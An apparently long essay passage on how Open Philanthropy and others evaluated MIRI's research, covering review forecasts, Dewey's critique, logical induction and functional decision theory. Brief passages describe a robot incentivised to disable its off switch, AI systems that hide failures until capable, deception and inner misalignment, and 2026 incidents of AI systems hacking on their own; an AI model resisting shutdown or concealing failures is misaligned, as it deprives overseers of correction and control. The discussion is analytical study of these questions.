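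Most of the academics' reviews are easy to place under his three labels, though the academics did not use them. One reader of *Inductive Coherence* was "not extremely impressed" but acknowledged that others might feel differently. The other was "unexcited" by the particular problems but "quite enthusiastic" about the general area. Both reviews count as meh. Reviewer A thought the proofs in *Asymptotic Convergence* did not establish the results, which counts as bad. Reviewer B wrote that the paper's conclusions add very little to what people already know, which counts as meh at best. The academic who read the reflection paper was impressed, which counts as good.

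The Brier score is a standard way to grade such forecasts. It is the sum of the squared differences between the probability forecast for each possible verdict and the outcome, which is 1 for the verdict that came true and 0 for the other two. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives each verdict one chance in three always scores 0.67.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | Academic reviews | Brier scores |
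|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | meh, meh | 0.24, 0.24 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | bad, meh | 0.75, 0.31 |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | good | 1.30 |

On the two papers about logical uncertainty, Soares averages 0.39, which is clearly better than guessing. The reflection paper brings his average over all five reviews to 0.57, which is only slightly better than guessing. Five reviews are too few to say much about his skill. He had expected most readers not to understand the reflection paper and a few to dismiss it as impossible because of Gödel's theorem, but its reviewer understood it well enough to notice a missing component. Fallenstein and Kumar had written the paper for an existing discipline, and a specialist in that discipline could see what was good about it.

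Soares also wrote that he would be "quite surprised if the reviewers found serious technical flaws". He was wrong, because reviewer A found real gaps in the proof of the main lemma of *Asymptotic Convergence*. Soares had also said he would be surprised if anyone called the paper's main theorem false, and nobody did. Soares replied, alongside Taylor's clarifications, that the proof was "a bit lax", which was generous to MIRI.

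According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had predicted that neither the academics nor the advisers were likely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Soares was more optimistic about the advisers. He thought they would most likely call *Inductive Coherence* good progress on MIRI's own agenda, with a probability of 45%, and he gave the reflection paper 50%. He expected a poor verdict only on how much the papers would reduce the risk from AI. Open Philanthropy's verdict was negative on both points, so the advisers' low opinion of MIRI's progress was partly unexpected.

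### What an expected verdict is worth

Suppose a funder thinks it equally likely that MIRI has made real progress and that it has not. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a reviewer would say "meh" with probability 0.6 if there were real progress and 0.7 if there were none. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of progress after one such review:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30 / 0.65 ≈ 46%

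The funder's belief falls by only four percentage points. Five independent reviews of this kind would lower it to about 32%. But if the reviewers all said "meh" because nobody outside MIRI knows why the problem is interesting, they were not independent in Goldman's sense.

A surprising finding is stronger evidence than a lukewarm verdict. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that reviewers would find a serious gap in 10% of papers from a group that checks its proofs carefully and 30% of papers from a careless one. One such gap would lower a funder's belief that MIRI is careful from 50% to 25%. On these numbers, a funder would learn more from reviewer A's paragraph on Lemma 7 than from several pages of lukewarm comments.

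These results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Soares believed there had been real progress, so his forecast suggests a 60% chance of a "meh" given real progress, but a sceptic need not accept his figure. If real progress in the theory of reasoning would excite most experts, and only 30% of them would say "meh", the same review would lower the funder's belief to 30%. If instead reviewers usually call worthless work bad, and would say "meh" about it only 40% of the time, the review would raise the funder's belief to 60%. Bayes' rule does not vindicate MIRI, but it shows that people who disagree about the verdict probably disagree about how good work of this kind would look to a stranger.

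### Yudkowsky on results that look easy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, thought the most useful work would look unimpressive. He explained why in an email that MIRI shared with Open Philanthropy before the reviews and Soares later published.

His example is the off switch. A robot that earns 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. If its designers also give it 10 points for being switched off, it has a reason to get itself switched off, because the task might fail. Researchers call the property the designers want "utility indifference", and it is surprisingly hard to specify. An early proposal by Stuart Armstrong did not work at all. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anybody who has seen it fail knows there is a problem to solve before building the robot.

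He expected the methods that eventually make real systems safe to have "very simple cores". Each would take about three paragraphs to state, and any reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for five years would feel they could have thought of it. His example was the causal model, whose core idea is simple even though Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the theory, proved many clever things about it. He wrote that when a MIRI result looks hard, it is usually because MIRI's researchers are still confused and "grasping at complicated results".

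Yudkowsky is right that good ideas often look obvious once explained, so a funder should not dismiss a result because it looks easy. This is a fair criticism of Open Philanthropy's question about how long others would need to get comparable results. But trivial ideas also look easy, and if useless ideas look easy about as often as useful ones do, how easy a result looks is no evidence either way.

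The argument also gives little support to the papers under review. The convergence proof for EvOp and the machinery for reflection in HOL are both long and intricate. By Yudkowsky's standard, the difficulty that impressed the reflection paper's reviewer is irrelevant, and MIRI's real contribution is posing problems clearly enough that other people can see they are open. Open Philanthropy did give MIRI credit for this, but based on MIRI's early writing about AI risk rather than these papers.

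### A track record as the alternative test

If a theory's supporters predict that experts will be unimpressed, the theory needs some other test, because people with worthless theories can correctly predict the same thing and say that the experts would need more time to understand. Beckstead had invited MIRI to propose a better test if it thought the review was a waste of time. Open Philanthropy wrote afterwards that it saw no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as having long conversations with MIRI staff and other safety researchers. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) still lists the difficulty of evaluating technical quality among the reasons for the small first grant.

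Soares wrote that MIRI's researchers choose problems largely by mathematical intuition and had found it really difficult to convey the reasoning behind those intuitions. He hoped a track record would make the intuitions easier for outsiders to judge, as MIRI solved the problems or failed to.

He could already point to a few results. One used Löb's theorem, a result about self-reference in logic, to show that two different computer programs can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without leaving themselves open to exploitation. In that game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Another result came from the two papers on logical uncertainty, which Soares had counted as one achievement although Open Philanthropy sent them out for review separately. Surprisingly, the simple ways of respecting logical relations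 were incompatible with the simple ways of learning from statistical patterns, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction.

This was a reasonable answer, and it gave MIRI something to lose. A track record is also the kind of evidence that Goldman considers most useful to a novice. But a record of solving problems of one's own choosing does not show that the problems matter, since a composer of chess puzzles could have a perfect record. The record would be evidence of relevance only if it included cases of engineers using MIRI's results to find or fix a fault in an actual AI system.

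### Dewey's argument from missing advocates

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Daniel Dewey wrote that he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest examples to what HRAD seeks are AIXI and Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he thought this was much less than MIRI was claiming for its own work. One can in principle describe a neural network as a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network might fail. He tentatively put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI systems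 at around 25%.

Dewey's other argument was that few AI researchers strongly supported HRAD, which he took as evidence against it. He would have expected a reasonable number of them to recognise good basic science even if its style was unfamiliar, and he would have expected more interest if the work applied to systems like today's. In terms of the calculation above, he thought good work would usually find some advocates, so their absence should lower a funder's confidence by more than a few points.

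Dewey accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing explained some of the indifference, but he thought they did not explain most of it, for three reasons. First, the reviewers had described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some had praised the reflection paper. Prejudiced or baffled readers would have been more dismissive and made more mistakes. Second, he had talked with the technical advisers at length and was fairly sure that their views came from their technical knowledge and research taste. He called their assessment probably the biggest single piece of evidence on this point. Third, other topics that MIRI had promoted had attracted researchers. Students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on how to specify human values and how to keep AI systems correctable, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had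 made value alignment a central theme of his work.

The last reason is the most persuasive because it is close to a controlled comparison. The same outsiders promoted several topics in the same odd style, and academics took up some of them but not HRAD. The comparison is imperfect, since a machine learning researcher can more easily turn "learn what people want" into an experiment than "assign probabilities to undecided theorems". MIRI's isolation might therefore have held HRAD back more than it did the other topics.

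Dewey then raised a counterexample to his own argument. He was "pretty sure" that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant step forward for philosophy, mainly because a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it thought so. Yet it had few advocates among professional philosophers, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He had rejected that explanation for HRAD, and he defended treating the two cases differently by saying that HRAD had no comparable group of expert admirers.

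If good work by MIRI can go unappreciated in philosophy, as this defence claims, then the number of MIRI's advocates in AI is also weak evidence about the quality of its work. The remaining evidence is the opinion of the few people who examined HRAD closely, mostly the four advisers. Christiano, the most experienced of them, was also the most favourable.

Given the doubts about applicability and the missing advocates, Dewey put the chance at about 20% that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if it reached maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought another approach was likely to work and would leave little for HRAD to add. That approach, based largely on Christiano's writing, was to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Such a system could reach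 a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would not need to imitate human judgment perfectly, since even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they do not want to be killed.

Dewey still wanted enough HRAD work to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

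### Replies to Dewey

One commenter with four years in machine learning thought the AI community's response to HRAD was not very informative, because most researchers had never come across the problems, whereas philosophers at least knew what decision theory was. This is a good objection to judging HRAD by how many researchers advocate it, but it does not apply to the reviewers, who had read the papers.

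Commenters also debated the choice of advisers. One had followed MIRI since 2011 without being convinced by its research directions, but worried that Christiano's approach, because it resembles ordinary machine learning, might fail for reasons that machine learning researchers collectively overlook. Someone then pointed out that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted similarly critical advisers before making a grant to OpenAI, where Christiano and Amodei worked by then. A commenter replied that they could not think of anyone outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano, who had started out pursuing MIRI's approach himself. The critic then named eight people from an online forum for agent foundations, three of whom had since joined MIRI.

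Neither panel would have been neutral. The people on the forum had chosen to work on MIRI's problems, presumably because they already thought them worthwhile, while the advisers had chosen to work on something else. Nguyen describes this difficulty in choosing referees.

Dewey's final step, from 20% to 10%, also drew criticism. One reply under his post called it "much too early" to rank Christiano's approach above HRAD, because Christiano's approach had received perhaps a tenth as much public discussion and its critics had mostly not written down their objections. One serious objection, which a later commenter credits to Wei Dai, an independent researcher, is that an AI system whose human overseers forbid a dangerous but effective technique may lose out to a rival whose overseers do not care about the danger. Christiano answered that his proposals were easier to criticise because they were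 concrete enough to write as code. He added that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems, since Solomonoff induction can generalise badly for much the same reasons as a neural network. Dewey found the case for Christiano's approach easier to follow, even though Christiano was the only person making it. Dewey may have been right about which approach was better, but he was comparing two programmes that had hardly started.

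Two other comments suggested how HRAD might become easier to test. One compared it to temporal logic, which programmers use to state requirements such as "any process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". Temporal logic helps people avoid errors even though it covers only one aspect of a program, so HRAD might also be useful without providing the complete description that Dewey had in mind. The other commenter complained that HRAD had no empirical feedback, and promised to take more notice when a theory paper proposed an experiment that could disprove it. Dewey suggested looking at AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. It has to estimate the result of a search through possible moves that is too long to finish, which is a form of logical uncertainty. If HRAD is a good theory of such reasoning, it should help people understand how programs like AlphaGo can fail, and outsiders could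 check its predictions about those failures without sharing MIRI's intuitions.

A further reply on LessWrong, where the post also appeared as *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, quoted the argument that funders should cover the range of reasonable assumptions about AI, and that nobody else was exploring MIRI's assumptions. The commenter did not dispute Dewey's numbers. The argument is a good reason to fund some HRAD, and Dewey agreed with it, but it does not make HRAD any more likely to work.

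### The deep learning condition ten years later

The advisers had given HRAD especially poor odds if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036. Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI roughly as AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

The condition looks much more likely to hold than it did in 2016. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes AI capabilities as still growing exponentially, perhaps faster now that developers have begun to use AI to build AI. People who sympathise with MIRI accept this too. *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research, praises agent foundations as the only part of the field that consistently aims at deep scientific understanding. In the discussion below it, the same writer grants that people were right to expect existing methods to lead towards human-level AI.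 On this account, developers have come much closer to it without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

This does not show that the advisers were right about HRAD, because they had said only what would happen if the condition held. The best evidence for their conclusion is an insider's comment on *What just happened?*. The commenter, whose main result is cited in the paper on cooperation through Löb's theorem, sees little connection between agent foundations and the AI systems that companies are now developing, and calls agent foundations "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. This is one person's opinion, but Goldman would give it more weight because it runs against the person's own interest.

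Another commenter says that several ideas machine learning researchers now use came mainly from theoretical safety research. These include deception by AI systems and "inner misalignment", in which a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. If this is correct, it fits Yudkowsky's claim that theory would help mostly through simple ideas that later seem obvious. It lends less support to HRAD's formal results, because someone can warn about inner misalignment without a theory of logical uncertainty.

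In 2016, Soares traced most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs. He thought basic research could more easily change which kind of advanced AI came first, and that aligning AI smarter than people would be much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons.

The first belief has held up poorly. Deep learning advanced, and agent foundations produced no rival to it. MIRI's defenders can argue that hardly anyone tried. A commenter on *What just happened?* says that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to attempting a physics-like theory of intelligence. But a funder in 2016 was deciding whether to support an effort of about that size.

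The second belief remains largely untested. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that some earlier fears do not apply to language models, but guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work is done. These are encouraging signs for Dewey's side, but MIRI's supporters already had a reply in 2017. One of the failures they listed under Dewey's post was a system whose goal matches the intended one while the system is weak but diverges from it as the system grows stronger. Both sides would therefore expect good behaviour from today's models, so by the earlier calculation it should change a funder's view only a little.

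People also disagree about whether Dewey's preferred approach has done more good than harm. The second part of *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers who worked on machine learning played a major role in advancing AI capabilities, and helped the three leading companies pursue human-level AI in the name of safety. Others reply that capabilities would have been easier to advance than alignment whatever safety researchers did. Dewey did not include this possible harm in his comparison, and a funder who accepts the accusation might undo some of Dewey's reduction from 20% to 10%.

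Bad behaviour could be more informative. Dewey expected that if a lack of basic theory was dangerous, some early systems would probably fail in ways that revealed it, and researchers worried about alignment would notice. He allowed that a system might hide some failures until it was very capable. Commenters on *What just happened?* refer to a series of hacking incidents in 2026 in which AI systems acted on their own, so developers now have failures to study. If ordinary training and monitoring permanently stop these failures, that will count in Dewey's favour. If they keep returning in new forms, and investigators find they need a better account of how the systems reason, MIRI will have the kind of evidence it could not offer the reviewers in 2016.

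## Logical induction and the single review behind a larger grant

MIRI had not yet written up *Logical Induction* when it submitted its work for the 2016 reviews. Within about a year, the paper helped persuade Open Philanthropy to give MIRI much more money. Open Philanthropy relied heavily on one reader's opinion, so the case shows what a funder who cannot check the mathematics can learn from a single good review.

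### Beliefs as share prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a program's probabilities as prices in a market where every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A program that gives a statement a probability of 30% on day n must buy or sell shares in it for 30 cents that day. A theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements, and the program has to set sensible prices long before the prover proves or disproves the statements being traded.

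Traders bet against these prices. Each trader is a program that, on day n, may spend time polynomial in n deciding what to buy and sell. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader has already risked $4.50 on shares that might have been worthless. From day 10 on, each share is certainly worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing.

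The general definition also has to value shares in unsettled statements. On each day, the trader's cash and shares are valued under every way of labelling all statements true or false that is logically compatible with the prover's list so far. A trader "exploits" the market if these values, across all days and all such labellings, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A gambler who doubles the stake after every loss does not exploit the market, because the possible losses are unlimited. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

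### A trader that bets on digits of pi

Let φ_n be the statement that the 10ⁿth digit of pi is a 7. φ_n is quick to write down, but computing the digit by known methods takes at least about 10ⁿ steps, which soon becomes too many for a polynomial-time trader. Suppose a share in φ_n pays $1 if φ_n is true, and the market prices it at 4 cents on every day n. A trader can buy one share, wait for the prover to settle it, and then buy another. If the digits have no pattern that such a trader could find, about a tenth of its shares will pay out. After 1,000 purchases, it will have spent $40 and received about $100. Its losses are limited because it never holds more than one unsettled share and the proportion of winning shares approaches one in ten. The trader therefore exploits this market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

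If the price were 25 cents, another trader could sell shares, collecting 25 cents each time and paying out $1 a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 15 cents. The same reasoning rules out any prices that keep straying from 10 cents by more than some fixed amount. The price of φ_n on day n must therefore approach 10 cents, even if the prover takes until about day 10ⁿ to find the digit.

The forecaster in the invented theorem about pi also ended up near 10%, but only because it was told to count 7s. A logical inductor reaches 10% without any instructions about pi, because the infinitely many traders it must withstand include one that bets on digits. This result assumes that the digits are hard to predict, which nobody has proved. If they had a usable pattern, some trader would profit from it until the prices reflected it.

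Other traders enforce logical relations. If the prices of the ten statements giving the possible values of a digit add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and collect $1 when the prover finds the digit. The ten prices must therefore come to total $1. A logical inductor thus handles both logical relations and statistical patterns, which *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* had handled separately. It also works on growing batches of identical coin tosses, where the weighted average forecaster had failed, provided that the digits of pi standing in for the coins are hard to predict.

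Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve properties people have wanted in a reasoner of this kind. They designed logical inductors to have two of these properties, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and the other ten follow. The best reason to expect a specialist to admire the work is that so much follows from one short condition.

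### Why such prices exist

It is not obvious that any program can set these prices, because prices and trades depend on each other. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so traders should buy it, but false at 60 cents, so they should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who goes from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

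The logical induction algorithm lists all the polynomial-time traders and takes one more into account each day. It makes copies of each trader with spending limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could break a copy's limit. It then merges the copies into one large trader, giving exponentially less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with higher limits. The merged trader can never lose more than $2, and if any trader on the list could exploit the market, so could the merged one. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader gains almost nothing. These gains shrink so fast that their total stays finite, so neither the merged trader nor any trader on the list can exploit the market.

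### Guarantees without a date

The trader that bets on pi also shows how little the theorem guarantees about any particular day. Suppose the prover settles φ_n on day 10ⁿ. The trader buys its first share on day 1, and the prover settles that bet on day 10. The trader then buys a second share, which is settled on day ten billion, and then a third, which is settled on a day whose number has more than ten billion digits. A cleverer trader would make money faster, and Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their traders to make the proofs easy. But they also prove that no program can calculate, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to work out whether any statement has a proof, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that. The limit applies to every logical inductor, so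 a better algorithm will not remove it.

If you replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor. The adviser's objection to *Inductive Coherence*, that it gave no guarantees about the present moment, therefore applies here too.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and give no running time for it, since that depends on details such as the order in which it lists the traders. The algorithm also has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. They compare it with Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. Solomonoff induction's basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. They hope that logical induction will supply a similar method for reasoners that lack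 the time to work everything out. This hope is reasonable, but it is a forecast about future engineering, and the proofs are not evidence for or against it.

### The 2017 decision

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. This was $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected in 2016. It now aimed to provide about half of MIRI's budget instead of a quarter. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant was by far the largest MIRI had ever received, and it depended on MIRI raising the other half of its budget elsewhere.

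Open Philanthropy had renewed and increased its support sooner than expected, and gave two main reasons. The first was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy did not name the researcher but gave three qualifications:

1. The researcher was interested in AI safety.
2. At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding.
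3. The machine learning community generally regarded the researcher as outstanding.

Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone who met these conditions as well and was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The second reason was that it had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy added that it would not generally give any laboratory a grant of this size because of one review. The review mattered in combination with the earlier case for MIRI, which included its thoughtfulness about AI risk, its unusual perspective, its history in the field, and its close match with Open Philanthropy's values. On balance, the technical advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that MIRI's research was valuable. But it wrote that there was now a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial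 chance of being extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety.

### What one enthusiastic reader adds

The academics' complaints in the lukewarm 2016 reviews were about other, weaker papers. Someone could agree with every complaint and still think logical induction was excellent, so this review shouldn't be counted as evidence against the earlier ones.

How much weight a funder should give a favourable review depends on how the funder obtained it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an outstanding machine learning researcher has a 30% chance of being very impressed by logical induction if the work is valuable and a 5% chance if it is not. If a funder picks one such researcher in advance and the review is glowing, the odds that the work is valuable rise by a factor of 6. If the funder asks ten researchers and learns only that at least one was very impressed,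 the factor is about 2.4, because that would happen 97% of the time if the work is valuable and 40% of the time if it is not. If the funder also learns that none of the other nine was very impressed, the odds instead fall by a factor of about 2.6 from where they started. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked about logical induction, so an outsider cannot tell which of these calculations comes closest.

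The first two qualifications also allow for selection bias. Researchers interested in AI safety may be more inclined to like MIRI's work, although the advisers who disliked it were interested in AI safety too. The second requires only one adviser's good opinion, and Open Philanthropy does not name that adviser either. The third is the strongest, because a reputation across machine learning does not depend on people friendly to MIRI.

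The reviewer's anonymity is a bigger problem for outsiders here than anonymity was in 2016, when a patient reader could check Reviewer A's published objections to Lemma 7 without knowing who A was. This time the public got only a summary of the reviewer's opinion and credentials. Readers can't tell from the announcement whether the reviewer checked any proofs, found the idea beautiful, or thought it would help with neural networks. Donors deciding whether to supply the other half of MIRI's budget couldn't tell either. MIRI's announcement quoted Open Philanthropy's paragraph about the review in full, and donors who gave because of it were not making a second, independent judgment.

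The review is probably better evidence of quality than of relevance. Open Philanthropy introduced it by recalling that it had struggled to evaluate the technical quality of MIRI's research, and a leading machine learning researcher can judge well whether a result about prediction is deep. Such a researcher can also forecast how AI systems will develop, but so could the four advisers. On balance, their views had not changed enough to remove the doubts about relevance. The review does weaken Dewey's argument from missing advocates, because the reviewer was an eminent AI researcher who was enthusiastic about HRAD's best result.

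The grant could still make sense for a funder who expected the research to fail. If a review raises the chance that a project is extremely valuable from 2% to 5%, the project will still probably come to nothing, but its expected value has more than doubled. Open Philanthropy reasoned in this way, though it published no such figures. The argument works only if the small probability is roughly right, which is hard to judge from a single opinion.

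### A $1,000 bet on the next review

Most donors could not commission a review and had to judge by other signs. Gregory Lewis did so on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. In 2016, after the first grant, he argued that MIRI had published little for an organisation that spent about $2 million a year. He also found few academic endorsements or collaborations and little interest from industry. He thought that MIRI had received about as fair a hearing as it could hope for, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with it before. He thought the verdict was more likely due to poor research or a mistaken agenda than to a failure of communication.

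Soares replied that the reviewers had read the wrong papers for this purpose. He thought the impressive part of the two papers on logical uncertainty was noticing that their approaches conflict, not proving the theorems. The proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week, though the version MIRI submitted had gaps. He also said that MIRI had offered a more conventionally academic paper, on how agents can learn to predict one another, but Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria. Lewis thought MIRI should have sent whatever academics would rate most highly, since people doubted the quality of its work.

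Lewis also discounted bloggers' excitement about logical induction because he believed they were close to MIRI. He was partly right. One of them, Qiaochu Yuan, had been an unpaid intern at MIRI, had tutored its staff and had attended three of its early workshops. Another, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had never worked with MIRI as far as Soares knew. Given Goldman's point about independence, it is right to ask whether endorsers have ties to the group whose work they endorse.

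Lewis then bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not evaluate MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would donate the money to a charity the winner chose. After the 2017 grant, Lewis conceded, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis also lost a similar bet after four months to another forum user, who had predicted that Open Philanthropy would report more confidence in MIRI or increase its grant within two years.

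The bets were a good way to make a disagreement precise, but they tested a forecast about Open Philanthropy, not the research. Lewis lost because one reader whom Open Philanthropy trusted was very impressed. If that person had been too busy to read the paper, Lewis might have won, even though the theorems would have been the same.

The winner of the second bet made a better point against relying on publications. He argued that trusting mathematics journals is also a choice of experts, which people have to justify by looking at where good mathematics has come from. This is easy to justify for correctness and novelty, and Lewis was right to want evidence of that kind. But journals have no comparable record of identifying the theorems that will make AI safer. A thin publication record is also weaker evidence against a group that gains little from publishing, although outsiders can reasonably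 ask such a group for some other sign of quality.

### Publication and later use

Lewis had said that his doubts would probably resolve themselves if logical induction took off. MIRI told him in 2016 that it was submitting the paper to journals. The Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online series of research reports, listed the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues that September, but MIRI's website describes the full version as a preprint. The shorter 2017 version omits the proofs for lack of space and refers readers to the full version. Someone who read only the shorter version could judge whether the definitions were sensible and the claims interesting, but not whether the theorems were true.

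Researchers still use logical induction to explain what a solution to logical uncertainty could look like. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to work on the field's open problems, mentions it in a discussion of programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With limited time, it either finds a proof or does not, and it cannot act on a high probability that the opponent will cooperate. Logical induction offers a way to assign that probability. This is a sign that, ten years after the paper appeared, the result has lasted among people who work on such problems, but it is not an example of engineers using it to make an AI system safer.

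## Functional decision theory before philosophy referees

Open Philanthropy published only a summary of the review that helped MIRI win its 2017 grant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz published, under his own name, much of his referee report on another piece of MIRI's work, functional decision theory (FDT). Dewey had suspected that philosophers undervalued MIRI's decision theory, and the report gives one philosopher's reasons for sending such a paper back.

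### Newcomb's problem with numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed your choice before you arrived and put the million in the opaque box only if she expected you to take that box alone.

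Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) compare acts by what they would cause. Your choice can't change the contents of the boxes. If the million is there with probability p, the opaque box alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So CDT followers take both. The predictor expects this, so they usually leave with $1,000.

FDT followers treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The predictor, in modelling them, has in effect worked out the same function, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer. FDT followers therefore ask which output would have the best results everywhere that someone computes the function, including in the predictor's model:

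- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT followers choose the act a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a)], where V is the value of the outcome and "do" means imagining that one sets a variable by hand and changes only what depends on it. FDT followers imagine setting the output of their decision function instead of the act, so they choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)]. Here P stands for their probabilities and G for a diagram of what depends on what.

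Evidential decision theory (EDT), the other standard theory, also favours one box, because taking one box would be good news about its contents. EDT and FDT disagree when an act is good news about something that does not depend on your decision function. Suppose an honest predictor tells you by letter that either your house has no termites and you will pay her $1,000, or it has termites and you will not pay. Paying would then prove that the house has no termites, so EDT followers pay. But the termites do not depend on anyone's decision function, so FDT followers, like CDT followers, do not pay.

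The theory becomes stranger when both boxes are transparent. An FDT follower who can see the million still leaves the $1,000 behind, because a function that output "take both" on seeing a full box would usually have led the predictor to leave that box empty. The same reasoning applies to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer makes a threat only when she predicts that the victim will pay $1,000 to prevent $1 million of damage, and she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. People who would pay always receive the threat and lose $1,000, while those who would refuse lose $1 million 0.09% of the time, or $900 on average. FDT followers therefore refuse, even after they have received the threat and know that the blackmailer has misjudged them.

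### Major revisions, then rejection

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), says he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for an unnamed philosophy journal. They had already revised it once. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper. He still thought it could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision, and pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

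He thought a paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this paper met only the first of these four standards. He did not have to agree with a paper to recommend it, since he is rarely convinced by the published papers he reads. His post therefore separates his reasons for rejecting the theory from his reasons for not recommending the paper.

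### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

Schwarz objects that the theory itself gives "insane" advice. Suppose paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, and you are certain nobody will ever blackmail you again. An FDT follower refuses to pay, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option. He admits that this is not much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational and neither side can prove its verdict "from neutral premises".

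Yudkowsky and Soares argue against relying on such reactions. Suppose you are dying in a desert, and a driver will rescue you only if she predicts that you will pay her $1,000 once you are safely in town. Many people think it rational to pay on arrival. Yet the problem has the same structure as the one with two transparent boxes, where most people would take both. They suggest that people answer differently because the desert makes the danger more vivid, or because cheating a rescuer feels immoral. The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust intuitions about both cases, but it does not show which intuition to give up.

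FDT's defenders would rather judge a decision theory by how well its followers do. Schwarz answers that this depends on which people you compare. Among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. Over a lifetime, selfish FDT followers may well do better, because fewer blackmailers will approach them. But an engineer could get the same benefit by building a CDT follower proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission.

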